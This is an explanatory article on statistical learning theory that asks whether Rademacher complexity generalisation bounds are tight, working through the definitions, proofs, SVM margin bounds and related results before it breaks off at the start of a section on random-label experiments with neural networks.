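# Are Rademacher complexity bounds tight for neural networks?

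## What does Rademacher complexity measure, and what would make a bound tight?

Rademacher complexity measures how flexible a class of models is on a given set of data points. Each point is given a random plus or minus sign, and the complexity is how well the best-matching model in the class agrees with the signs, averaged over all ways of drawing them. A class with high complexity can fit noise, so a good fit to real data is weak evidence that a model from that class has learned anything. Theorems use the complexity to bound how much worse a model will do on new data than on its training data. Researchers began using it in machine learning around 2000, and it is now a standard tool for analysing support vector machines, boosting and neural networks.

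Researchers dispute how useful Rademacher complexity is for neural networks. Modern networks often have many more weights than training examples and still do well on new data. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary image classifiers can fit random labels, and in 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter constructed learning problems in which a family of guarantees, including Rademacher bounds, fails. Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, calls the bounds for deep networks "very loose" and lists both the criticisms and a growing number of replies. Defenders of the bounds regard them as tight for simpler models, such as support vector machines. The disagreement is partly about mathematics and partly about the word "tight", which the two sides use for different properties.

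### Training error, test error and uniform convergence

A learning algorithm receives n examples. Each is a pair of an input x, such as an image, and a label y, which is +1 for "cat" and −1 for "not a cat". The theory treats the examples as independent draws from one unknown probability distribution. The training error of a model h, written $\hat L(h)$, is the fraction of the n examples that h gets wrong. The test error $L(h)$, also known as population error, is the probability that h gets a fresh draw wrong. The generalisation gap is $L(h) - \hat L(h)$. A held-out test set can easily estimate $L(h)$, so a theoretical bound is mainly useful for explaining why the gap is small and what would make it larger.

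For one model chosen before anyone looks at the data, the gap is easy to control. The training error is then an average of n independent zero-or-one outcomes with mean $L(h)$, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on such averages, gives

$$L(h) - \hat L(h) \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the right-hand side is about 0.012.

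The argument fails for a trained model because Hoeffding's inequality does not apply when the model depends on the same examples used to measure its error. Telgarsky illustrates this with a classifier that stores the training set, returns the stored label for any input in that set, and returns a useless answer for every other input. Its training error is zero, but its test error can be 1.

The classical remedy is to prove a guarantee for every model that training might have returned. These models belong to a hypothesis class H fixed in advance, such as all networks of a given architecture whose weights stay below a given size. Uniform convergence means that, with high probability, training and test error are close for all members of H at once, including whichever one the algorithm picks. A one-sided version limits only how far test error exceeds training error. A two-sided version limits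 the absolute difference, so it also rules out models in H that do much worse on the training set than on fresh data.

If H has k members, we can apply Hoeffding's inequality to each and add up the failure probabilities, a step known as the union bound. The guarantee becomes $\sqrt{\ln(k/\delta)/(2n)}$. For 1,000 models and the same n and δ, it is about 0.022, less than twice the figure for a single model. The guarantee grows slowly with k because k appears inside a logarithm. But a neural network with real-valued weights belongs to an infinite class, so ln k is infinite, and Rademacher complexity is used in its place.

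Telgarsky calls this strategy "brute-force" because it may control far more models than training would ever produce. Most criticism of these bounds for neural networks expands on this point.

### The definition and the standard bound

Let F be a class of real-valued functions and S = (z₁, …, zₙ) the sample. The empirical Rademacher complexity of F on S is

$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(F) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma \, \sup_{f \in F} \, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i f(z_i),$$

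where the σᵢ are independent signs, each +1 or −1 with probability one half, and "sup" means the largest value over the class (or the least upper limit, if no function attains it). Sutherland (2025), in *Rademacher Complexity*, gives a geometric reading. Replace each function by the list of its n outputs, which is a point in n-dimensional space. The class becomes a set of points, and the complexity measures how far that set extends in the direction of a random vector of signs.

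Two classes matter for a learning problem. One is H itself, the predictors. The other is the loss class, written ℓ∘H, which contains for each h the function that assigns to an example the loss of h on it (here 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise). The standard bound uses the loss class. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

$$L(h) \le \hat L(h) + 2\,\mathrm{Rad}_S(\ell \circ H) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

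The last term accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.041 for any function class, so the complexity term is what matters in most disputes about neural networks.

For binary classification, the complexity of the loss class is exactly half that of the predictors, $\mathrm{Rad}_S(\ell \circ H) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{Rad}_S(H)$, so the middle term of the bound is $\mathrm{Rad}_S(H)$. If h outputs +1 or −1, its loss on an example is (1 − y·h(x))/2. The constant 1/2 averages to zero against the random signs, which leaves half the sum of −σᵢyᵢh(xᵢ). Since yᵢ is fixed, −σᵢyᵢ is still a fair random sign, and the equality follows. For other losses, Talagrand's contraction lemma gives an inequality: if the loss changes by at most M times the change in the prediction, the complexity of the loss class is at most M times that of the predictors.

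This calculation doesn't use the labels, so replacing every label in the training set with a coin flip leaves the complexity of H on those inputs unchanged. It can change the training error, or the size of the class that an algorithm needs to make the training error small.

Rademacher complexity depends on the inputs as well as the function class. Sutherland considers linear functions with bounded weights on two inputs. If the inputs are far apart, the class can produce nearly any pair of outputs. If they are close together, the two outputs must be nearly equal, so no function in the class can match the random signs when the signs differ, which happens half the time. The same architecture can therefore have low complexity on one data set and high complexity on another, which is an advantage over older measures that depend only on the class.

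### Why the bound holds

The proof, known as symmetrisation, bounds the expected value of the largest gap in the class, $\mathbb{E}\sup_h (L(h) - \hat L(h))$. It introduces a second, independent sample S′ of n hypothetical examples, called a "ghost sample". The test error $L(h)$ is the expected error of h on S′. Replacing $L(h)$ with the error on S′, and letting the choice of h depend on both samples, can only increase the expected largest gap. It is therefore enough to bound how much a single model's error can differ between two samples from the same source.

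Since zᵢ and its ghost partner zᵢ′ come from the same distribution, swapping them changes nothing on average. A swap flips the sign of the i-th term in the difference of the two errors. One may therefore decide every swap by a coin toss, which puts a random sign σᵢ in front of each term:

$$\mathbb{E}\sup_h \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\big(\ell(h,z_i') - \ell(h,z_i)\big).$$

We split this into a part for S′ and a part for S, and maximize each part over h separately. This gives two copies of the Rademacher complexity, which is why the bound has a factor of 2.

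The statement so far concerns averages over samples. To get one that holds for the sample at hand, the proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, by which a quantity that depends only slightly on each of many independent draws stays near its mean. Changing one example moves the largest gap and the empirical complexity by at most 1/n each. Applying the inequality to both quantities, with failure probability δ/2 each time, produces the term with the factor 3.

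Two steps in this argument give something away: the choice of h after seeing the ghost sample, and the separate choices of h for the two halves. One might suspect that a cleverer proof could do much better. The converse inequality, known as desymmetrisation, limits how much better. Koltchinskii (2006), in *Local Rademacher complexities and oracle inequalities in risk minimization*, puts both directions in one line, which in the present notation, with F for the loss class, reads

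$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Rad}^{\pm}_S(F_c) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\sup_{h \in H}\big|L(h) - \hat L(h)\big| \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Rad}^{\pm}_S(F).$$

The superscript marks a variant of the definition that takes the absolute value of the sum before the supremum. The class $F_c$ is the centred version of $F$, formed by subtracting from each function its population mean. For losses between 0 and 1, centring lowers the complexity by at most $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 examples.

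The proof of the lower bound uses the same argument in reverse. It starts from the centred functions with random signs and introduces the ghost sample, which cannot decrease the expected supremum. The distribution of f(zᵢ) − f(zᵢ′) is symmetric about zero, so removing the signs leaves the expected supremum unchanged. This leaves the difference between two sample averages. Each is within the uniform deviation of the true mean, so their difference is at most twice that deviation in expectation, which gives the factor of one half.

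Two-sided uniform convergence therefore holds for a class exactly when its Rademacher complexity is small, up to constants and a term of order $1/\sqrt n$. If the complexity is large, no other proof technique can show that training and test error are close across the class, because for typical samples they are far apart for some member. Conversely, if the two errors are far apart for some member of a class, the complexity of that class has to be large.

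Because random signs are symmetric, the same Rademacher complexity bounds both test error minus training error and training error minus test error. *Generalization*, a 2024 chapter of course notes on the theory of neural networks, states the theorem for training error minus test error. Suppose a class contains, for nearly every sample, some model that is wrong on 90 per cent of the training examples and right on almost all fresh data. No sensible algorithm would return that model, but its presence still raises the expected complexity of the loss class to about 0.45, and the standard bound then adds about 0.9 to every model's training error. Nagarajan and Kolter's counterexample uses a model of this kind, which is why an argument against two-sided uniform convergence is also an argument against Rademacher complexity.

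### Three small classes

A class with a single function has complexity 0. There is nothing to choose, and the average of a fixed output multiplied by a random sign is zero. In Sutherland's gloss, a given hypothesis is as likely to overestimate its own risk as to underestimate it. The standard bound reduces to training error plus 0.041 in the running example, which is somewhat worse than the 0.012 from Hoeffding's inequality but of the same order. (The variant with absolute values gives a small positive number here, about 0.008 for a function that always outputs +1. Telgarsky counts this against the variant, which was the original definition.)

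A class at the other extreme can realise every labelling of the n inputs. For any choice of signs, some member matches all of them, so the sum is n and the complexity is 1. The bound on test error is then training error plus 1.041. An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound of 1 or more is vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules out no error rate.

Between the two lies a class of 1,000 functions with outputs ±1 on 10,000 points. Massart's finite-class lemma bounds the complexity of any finite set V of output vectors by

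$$\mathrm{Rad}(V) \le \frac{\max_{v \in V}\|v\|_2\,\sqrt{2\ln|V|}}{n}.$$

The proof starts with the sum X = Σσᵢvᵢ for a fixed vector v. For every positive t, the average of $e^{tX}$ is at most $e^{t^2\|v\|^2/2}$, which is the average for a normal variable with mean zero and variance ‖v‖². The maximum of N such sums is at most 1/t times the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials $e^{tX}$. If c is the largest of the N norms, the mean of the maximum is therefore at most (ln N)/t + tc²/2, and the best choice of t gives $c\sqrt{2\ln N}$.

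A vector of 10,000 entries ±1 has length 100, so the lemma gives 100 × √(2 ln 1,000)/10,000, or about 0.037. With the confidence term added, the bound guarantees that each of the 1,000 classifiers has test error at most 0.078 above its training error. The direct union bound gave 0.022, so the Rademacher bound is about 3.5 times looser on a problem where simple counting already works, but it still applies when counting fails. Rademacher complexity can also reflect overlap between functions. If all 1,000 agree on nearly every point, their true complexity is far below 0.037, whereas the union bound still counts them as 1,000 separate functions.

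### From a fixed class to the learned weights

A Rademacher bound holds only for a class chosen before the data are seen. Otherwise one could choose the class containing only the trained network, which has complexity 0, and wrongly conclude that every network generalises. Yet bounds for neural networks usually contain the norm of the trained weights, which is known only after training.

A second union bound resolves the difficulty. Let H₀, H₁, H₂, … be the models whose weights have norm at most 1, 2, 4, and so on, each class containing the one before. Apply the standard bound to every class, but allow the k-th class a failure probability of only δ/((k+1)(k+2)). These probabilities add up to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ all the bounds hold together. After training, look up the smallest class that contains the learned weights w and use its bound:

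$$L(w) \le \hat L(w) + 2\,\mathrm{Rad}_S(\ell\circ H_k) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2(k+1)(k+2)/\delta\big)}{2n}}.$$

The radius of that class is at most twice the norm of w, or 1 if the norm is below 1. When complexity grows in proportion to the radius, as it does in the usual estimates for linear models, the complexity term increases by at most a factor of 2, and a finer grid of radii reduces this factor. The confidence term rises only slightly, from 0.041 to 0.062 for weights of norm 1,000, which fall in class k = 10.

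The same construction works for balls centred on the initial weights, provided the initialisation does not depend on the data, and for any other quantity one can order in advance. The broader method of fitting within a sequence of classes and choosing among them is called structural risk minimisation. In every such scheme, the final guarantee covers every model in the ball, including those that no training run would reach, even though it appears specific to one trained model.

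Koltchinskii shrinks the class in a different way. His method starts with the whole class and bounds how far the model with the lowest training error can be from the best model available. That bound places the model in a smaller set of nearly optimal models. The method then repeats the argument on each smaller set until the bound stops improving. The complexity of the final set, called a local Rademacher complexity, can give guarantees that shrink almost as fast as $1/n$, while the standard bound never does better than $1/\sqrt n$. The gain depends on how similar the nearly optimal models are to one another. Koltchinskii notes that when the problem has several quite different best solutions, the basic version of the local bound is no longer tight and needs a subtler description of the class.

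### Three meanings of "tight"

A bound is *tight for the class* when its upper estimate of the complexity matches a lower estimate up to a constant or logarithmic factor. Massart's lemma is tight in this sense for 1,000 functions whose outputs are independent coin flips, where it gives an estimate of 0.037 and the true complexity is about 0.032. This kind of tightness depends only on how closely the bound estimates $\mathrm{Rad}_S(H)$, not on the training algorithm or the labels.

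A bound is *tight in the worst case* when, for some data distribution, some model in the class has an error as large as the bound allows. This holds for the class of all labellings, whose complexity of 1 allows a gap of 1 between training and test error. A classifier that stores the training labels and answers wrongly on every other input has that gap if the inputs never repeat.

A bound is *tight for the learned predictor* when it is close to the actual gap of the model trained on the actual data. For a network with a training error of 1 per cent and a test error of 4 per cent, a bound of 5 per cent on the test error is tight in this sense, while a bound of 90 per cent is non-vacuous but not tight.

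Leaving confidence terms aside, if a bound nearly equals the trained model's gap, then that model and distribution are a worst case for the bound, and the complexity estimate must be nearly exact. The converse is false, because a bound can be reached in the worst case and use an exact complexity estimate but still be far larger than the trained model's gap. Suppose the class is again all labellings, and the algorithm ignores its data and always returns the same classifier. The complexity is exactly 1 and the bound is reached in the worst case, but with 10,000 examples the returned classifier's gap is typically 0.005 or less. The bound is then at least 200 times too large, and a better estimate of the complexity can't help because the estimate is already exact.

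Telgarsky writes in the same set of notes that the complexity estimate for linear predictors is tight up to constants and that the bounds for deep networks are very loose. These statements are compatible because the first is about the class and the second is about the gap between training and test error. A tight bound on that gap would require either a class that excludes the badly behaved models or evidence that training comes close to the worst case.

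## How tight are the bounds for support vector machines?

Defenders of Rademacher complexity often start from the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes of points with a flat boundary as far as possible from both. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) makes the usual comparison, that the complexity gives non-vacuous bounds for SVMs and other kernel methods, while the norm-based bounds for deep networks are "still not tight enough". Larsen and Schalburg (2025) proved a stronger result for SVMs. Their upper bound, in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, matches a known lower bound up to a constant, and they wrote that it "finally pins down the exact generalization performance of a classic learning model". Defenders argue that if the method works this well for SVMs, its trouble with neural networks need not come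 from a flaw in the method.

SVMs are a good test because, like large networks, they can succeed with far more adjustable weights than training examples. They can have this many weights because a kernel maps the inputs into a space with many more dimensions, infinitely many for the popular Gaussian kernel. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines*, observe that SVMs often do well on new data despite this, and that the most prominent explanation is the margin.

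A linear classifier predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, the inner product of a weight vector w with the input x. If w has length 1, the margin y⟨w, x⟩ is the signed distance of x from the boundary, positive when the prediction is right. The hard-margin SVM returns the unit vector whose smallest margin on the training set is as large as possible. Finding the shortest w with yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ ≥ 1 for every example gives the same classifier. The nearest point then lies at distance 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so a large margin is equivalent to a small weight norm. In high dimensions, the solution often coincides with the minimum-norm interpolator. When no boundary separates the classes, the soft-margin SVM lets some points violate the constraint and penalizes each violation.

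### The complexity of linear functions

Let $F_B$ be the class of functions x ↦ ⟨w, x⟩ with ‖w‖ ≤ B, and suppose every input has norm at most R. For a given draw of signs, the best w points in the direction of Σσᵢxᵢ and has length B, so

$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(F_B) = \frac{B}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i x_i\Big\|.$$

By Jensen's inequality, the mean of a norm is at most the square root of the mean squared norm. Expanding the square gives cross terms σᵢσⱼ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩, which average to zero. What remains is

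$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(F_B) \le \frac{B}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i\|^2} \le \frac{BR}{\sqrt n}.$$

The number of dimensions does not appear, which is why the bound survives infinite-dimensional kernels.

Jensen's inequality could in principle lose a lot. The Khintchine–Kahane inequality limits the loss: the mean norm of a sum with random signs is at least $1/\sqrt2$ times its root mean square. A slightly weaker constant has a short proof. The fourth power of ‖Σσᵢxᵢ‖ has a mean of at most three times the square of the mean second power. A quantity with such limited extremes can't have a mean far below its root mean square, and Hölder's inequality turns this into a factor of $1/\sqrt3$. With the sharp constant,

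$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{B}{n}\sqrt{\sum\|x_i\|^2} \;\le\; \mathrm{Rad}_S(F_B) \;\le\; \frac{B}{n}\sqrt{\sum\|x_i\|^2}.$$

Mutually orthogonal inputs reach the upper end, while two identical inputs reach the lower end because their signs cancel half the time. *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) proves matching upper and lower bounds for other norms of w, up to constants that depend on the norm. For the ordinary norm, the estimate is tight for the class, because no better proof could lower it by more than 29 per cent. Replacing the individual input norms with R can loosen the estimate more, but only if many inputs are much shorter than the longest one.

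### From complexity to a margin bound

The complexity above concerns real-valued scores, and a guarantee about mistakes needs the complexity of the loss class. The contraction lemma connects the two only when the loss changes at a limited rate, whereas the 0–1 loss jumps at a score of zero. The standard remedy is the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the margin u goes from 0 to some chosen γ:

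$$\Phi_\gamma(u) = \min\big(1, \max(0,\, 1 - u/\gamma)\big).$$

The ramp loss is never below the 0–1 loss, so a bound on its population mean is also a bound on test error. It is never above the indicator of u ≤ γ, so its training average is at most $\hat L_\gamma(w)$, the fraction of training examples with margin at most γ, also known as the margin loss. Its slope is at most 1/γ, and by the contraction lemma the loss class has complexity at most $BR/(\gamma\sqrt n)$. Putting this into the standard bound gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every w with ‖w‖ ≤ B,

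$$L(w) \le \hat L_\gamma(w) + \frac{2BR}{\gamma\sqrt n} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With n = 10,000, R = 1, unit weight vectors and a margin of 0.1, the Rademacher term is 2/(0.1 × 100) = 0.2. If the SVM classifies every training point correctly with at least this margin, its test error is at most 0.24 with 95 per cent confidence. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) derives the same bound with γ = 1 and a longer weight vector (B = 10 in this example). It also explains why training a soft-margin SVM is a reasonable way to keep the bound small, because the training objective uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − u), a convex function that lies above the ramp loss and is easier to minimise.

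One has to choose the margin γ before seeing the data, or take a union bound over a grid of values, which loosens the result. Nagarajan's doctoral thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), describes how a larger γ shrinks the complexity term but puts more training points inside the margin.

The bound is also typically vacuous for an SVM fitted to labels chosen by coin flips, as it should be. The smallest margin of any unit vector w is at most its average margin. With random labels, the expected value of the best average margin over all unit vectors is exactly the Rademacher complexity of the unit ball, which is at most R/√n, or 0.01 in the example. At γ = 0.01 the Rademacher term is 2, which makes the bound vacuous. A margin of 0.1 on 10,000 points is ten times this limit on the expected margin.

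### Improvements since 1999

Peter Bartlett and John Shawe-Taylor proved the first margin bounds for SVMs in 1999. With R = 1 (for other radii, replace γ by γ/R), they bounded the error of a classifier that has margin at least γ on every training point by a constant times $\ln^2 n/(\gamma^2 n)$, plus a small confidence term. If some points fall inside the margin, the bound is the margin loss plus a constant times the square root of that quantity. In 2002, Bartlett and Shahar Mendelson used Rademacher complexity to remove the logarithms from the second bound, giving the result derived above.

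The Rademacher bound is looser than necessary when the training data contain few margin errors. An observed error rate near 25 per cent has a sampling uncertainty of order $1/\sqrt n$, but after zero errors in n trials the uncertainty is only of order 1/n. The derivation above is the same in both cases, so its complexity term falls as $1/\sqrt n$ even when every training point clears the margin. In 2003 David McAllester interpolated between the two cases with a PAC-Bayes argument, which bounds the average error of a randomly perturbed classifier. His bound had an additional term of order $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$, which Grønlund and colleagues removed in 2020.

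The table gives the leading terms and their values at n = 10,000 and γ = 0.1, leaving out constants and confidence terms. The unspecified constants differ, so the values show how the formulas behave but are not guarantees.

| Bound | No training point inside the margin | A fixed fraction inside the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor (1999) | $\ln^2 n/(\gamma^2 n)$: 0.85 | $\ln n/(\gamma\sqrt n)$: 0.92 |
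| Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) | $1/(\gamma\sqrt n)$: 0.10 | $1/(\gamma\sqrt n)$: 0.10 |
| McAllester (2003) | $\ln n/(\gamma^2 n) + \sqrt{\ln n/n}$: 0.12 | $\sqrt{\ln n}/(\gamma\sqrt n)$: 0.30 |
| Grønlund and colleagues (2020) | $\ln n/(\gamma^2 n)$: 0.092 | $\sqrt{\ln n}/(\gamma\sqrt n)$: 0.30 |
| Larsen and Schalburg (2025) | $\ln(e\gamma^2 n)/(\gamma^2 n)$: 0.056 | $1/(\gamma\sqrt n)$: 0.10 |

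The full theorem of Larsen and Schalburg is easier to read with three abbreviations: q for γ²n, t for the confidence term ln(e/δ)/n, and $\hat L_\gamma$ for the margin loss of w. There is a constant c such that, for any distribution on inputs of norm at most 1 with labels ±1, with probability at least 1 − δ over n examples, every unit vector w and every margin γ between $n^{-1/2}$ and 1 satisfy

$$L(w) \le \hat L_\gamma + c\left(t + \frac{1 + \ln q}{q} + \sqrt{t\,\hat L_\gamma + \frac{\hat L_\gamma}{q}\,\big(1 - \ln \hat L_\gamma\big)}\right).$$

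The proof replaces the infinite set of classifiers with a finite one. A random projection maps the inputs and w into k dimensions, and a random rounding moves w to a point on a grid of about $e^{ck}$ points, few enough for a union bound. The probability that rounding changes a score by more than γ/2 falls exponentially in γ²k. Grønlund and colleagues made this probability negligible by taking k of order $\ln n/\gamma^2$, which produces the ln n in their bound. Larsen and Schalburg noticed that rounding disturbs the training error and the test error in nearly the same way, so most of the disturbance cancels in the difference between them and a smaller k is enough.

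The matching lower bound comes from the 2020 paper. In the form that Larsen and Schalburg give it, for any γ between a constant times $n^{-1/2}$ and some fixed constant, and any τ between 0 and 1, there is a distribution with the following property. With constant probability over the sample, some unit vector w has a margin loss of at most τ and yet, for another positive constant c′ and with q = γ²n as before,

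$$L(w) \ge \hat L_\gamma + c'\left(\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{q}\,(1 - \ln\tau)} + \frac{\ln q}{q}\right).$$

If τ is a fixed fraction such as one quarter, the first term is a constant times $1/(\gamma\sqrt n)$. The plain Rademacher bound of 2002 already matches this, and two decades of refinement improved on it by at most a constant factor. The 2020 upper bound is worse than the Rademacher bound in this range. Ignoring constants, at n = 10,000 it is better only when fewer than about 11 per cent of the training points lie inside the margin.

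As τ goes to zero, the Rademacher bound stops matching. In the worked case, its complexity term stays at 0.2, while the hard-margin term of the 2025 theorem is 0.056c, where c is unspecified. At this sample size, the newer bound is larger if c is above 3.6. With a million examples, the terms are 0.02 and 0.001c, so the newer bound is larger only if c exceeds about 20.

### Which classifiers reach the lower bound?

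The lower bound, which Grønlund and colleagues describe as "purely existential", guarantees that some large-margin classifier does badly on some distribution, but not that the maximum-margin classifier does.

A small construction shows how the two can differ. Take mutually orthogonal unit vectors e₀, e₁, …, e₂₇₀₀ and let the inputs be xᵢ = (e₀ + eᵢ)/√2 for i from 1 to 2,700, all equally likely and all with label +1. A sample of 10,000 leaves about 66 of the inputs unseen. Let the weight vector w have the entry 0.1414 on e₀ and −0.1428 on the eᵢ of 48 unseen inputs. Its length is just under 1, and it has a margin of 0.1 on every training point. It misclassifies all 48 chosen inputs, so its test error is 48/2,700, or 1.8 per cent. The error can't be much larger at the same margin, because each misclassified input uses up part of the length of w, and a distribution on fewer inputs would leave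 too few unseen. The trade-off between these two constraints produces the logarithm in the lower bound.

The SVM trained on the same data makes no mistakes. By symmetry it gives every seen eᵢ the same positive weight, every unseen eᵢ a weight of zero, and e₀ a positive weight, so it also labels the unseen inputs correctly. Its margin is about 0.7. An error bound that covers all classifiers with a margin of 0.1 must still be at least 1.8 per cent. The Rademacher term is 0.2, so it is at most about eleven times as large as the tightest possible worst-case bound at this sample size.

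Grønlund and colleagues also proved a lower bound for the output of learning algorithms. For every algorithm there is a distribution on which, with probability at least 1/100, some unit vector has margin loss below τ on the sample but the algorithm's classifier has a test error of at least τ plus a constant times $1/(\gamma^2 n) + \sqrt{\tau/(\gamma^2 n)}$. This matches their upper bound apart from logarithmic factors, so no algorithm can improve much on the margin bounds for all distributions at once.

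For an example with τ = 0, suppose the inputs are 100 orthogonal unit vectors. One has nearly all the probability, each of the other 99 has probability 1/n, and coin flips decide the labels. For any labelling, some unit weight vector with entries ±0.1 achieves a margin of 0.1. Each rare input has a 37 per cent chance of being missing from the sample, in which case the algorithm can only guess its label. With n = 10,000, any algorithm's average test error is therefore at least 99 × 0.0001 × 0.37 × 0.5, or about 0.0018.

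### A guarantee for the SVM's own output

An older argument deals directly with the classifier that the SVM returns. Its weight vector, scaled so that yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ ≥ 1, is w = Σαᵢyᵢxᵢ. The multipliers αᵢ are nonnegative, sum to ‖w‖² = 1/γ², and are positive only for support vectors, the points that lie exactly at the margin. Suppose that retraining without example i gives a vector u that misclassifies xᵢ. Restoring the example then raises the minimum of ½‖w‖² by at least 1/(2R²), because u violates the restored constraint by at least 1. The increase is also at most αᵢ²R²/2, so αᵢ ≥ 1/R². Since the multipliers sum to 1/γ², at most R²/γ² of the n examples can cause such an error.

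In the running case, at most 100 of the 10,000 leave-one-out tests can fail. This bound is deterministic. *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (2026) also uses Lagrange multipliers to derive deterministic leave-one-out bounds for the hard-margin SVM. Only the last step, which bounds the expected test error, uses probability. A left-out example is drawn the same way as a fresh one, so if the data are always separable, the expected test error of an SVM trained on n − 1 examples is at most the expected value of R²/γ² divided by n. With a margin of 0.1 this is 0.01, with no hidden constant. That is less than six times the 0.0018 that no algorithm can beat on every distribution.

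This result bounds an average over samples, and Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, trace it to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1974. Turning it into a sharp bound that holds with high probability was a long-standing open problem. Hanneke and Kontorovich proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the sample is separable then

$$L(\hat w_{\mathrm{SVM}}) \le C\left(\frac{R^2}{\gamma^2 n} + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

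for a universal constant C, where R and γ are the radius and the maximum margin of the observed data. It has no logarithm of n, and the rate is the best possible up to constants.

Their method relies on stable compression rather than uniform convergence over a class of weight vectors. Stable compression means that a small subset of the sample determines the classifier and that deleting any of the other points leaves it unchanged. The support vectors of an SVM have this property. If k points determine the classifier, one can cut the sample into 2k blocks, and some k of them contain all the determining points. Training on those k blocks gives the same classifier as training on everything, so the remaining blocks serve as a test set. One doesn't know in advance which blocks to use, but there are fewer than $4^k$ choices, and a union bound over them adds a term of order k/n. Older compression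 arguments took the union over all subsets of k points, which added an extra factor of ln n.

In September 2026, the same two researchers proved a bound of the same form for the SVM without an offset term, in spaces of any dimension (Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2026, *Sharp margin-based generalization bounds for realizable SVM*). The new proof deletes sets of training constraints, tracks how the minimum-norm separator moves, and uses a ghost sample to convert a count of deletions into a probability.

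The SVM's guarantee is therefore better than any possible guarantee for all large-margin classifiers. The lower bound shows that the uniform bound must include the factor $\ln(\gamma^2 n)$, which the SVM bound does not need. Even in this favourable case, uniform convergence over the large-margin class is slightly loose for the learned predictor, though only by a logarithmic factor. Related theorems cover classifiers whose margin is close to the maximum. *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (2026) separates both kinds of margin result from guarantees for all linear classifiers, which must also cover those that fit the data with an arbitrarily small margin.

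However, the SVM's success may not come from maximising the margin. Hanneke and Kontorovich proved the same bound for the Perceptron, a much older algorithm that adds yᵢxᵢ to the weights after each mistake and stops after a full pass through the data without a mistake. The Perceptron is not designed to maximise the margin. The γ in its bound is the largest margin that any linear classifier could achieve on the sample, so it measures how easy the data are, whether or not the algorithm finds the classifier that achieves it.

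### Data without a gap between the classes

All these bounds depend on 1/γ, and many data sets have no empty strip around the boundary. For example, the inputs might be uniform on the unit circle, with labels given by the side of a fixed line through the centre. With n = 10,000 examples, the SVM finds this line almost exactly, and its average test error is about 1/(2n), or 0.00005. But some training points lie very close to the line, so the maximum margin is around 0.0003 and R²/(γ²n) is about 1,000.

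With a larger γ, the bound is no longer vacuous. For the correct line, the average ramp loss at margin γ is about γ/π, and the Rademacher term is 0.02/γ. Their sum is smallest near γ = 0.25, where each is 0.08. The resulting bound is 0.16 before adding the confidence term, more than 3,000 times the actual error. A better complexity estimate can't close this gap, because the estimate R/√n = 0.01 is already close to the exact complexity of unit-norm linear functions on these inputs, which is about 0.0089.

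The bound becomes loose in the step from scores to mistakes. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, explain this by comparing Rademacher complexity with the fat-shattering dimension, the largest number of points on which a class can realise every labelling with a margin of ε. For inputs of norm at most 1 and weights of norm at most B, the Rademacher complexity of the linear class needs on the order of (B/ε)² examples to fall below ε, but the fat-shattering dimension is only of order min{d, (B/ε)²} in d dimensions. The complexity of the predictors grows with the range of their outputs, and most of that range has little effect on a bounded loss. In the plane, where d is 2, the margin bound allows for flexibility that linear classifiers do not have.

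*Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) compares Rademacher bounds with the actual error in a high-dimensional linear classification problem and reports that the max-margin bounds "do not perform well." Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out a limit of all uniform convergence bounds in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, which is that they can rule out overfitting but cannot guarantee a low training error. For an SVM, this means the theory does not ensure that the chosen kernel will separate the classes with a useful margin.

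Vardi and colleagues argue that the dimension-free guarantee for linear predictors shows that preferring a small weight norm is often useful for a learning algorithm, "whether uniform convergence formally holds or not for some specific setup". This claim doesn't require a tight bound, and the circle is consistent with it. Minimising the norm gives an excellent classifier there, although the norm-based bound overstates its error by a factor of thousands.

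## What did training networks on random labels rule out?

When the labels are random, an SVM's margin shrinks and its bound becomes vacuous, as it should. A bound that depends only on a network's architecture is the same for real and random labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that standard image classifiers can fit random labels almost perfectly.

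### The experiments

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on two sets of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10 they trained small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, and two multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. On ImageNet they trained the full Inception V3. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a few examples at a time.

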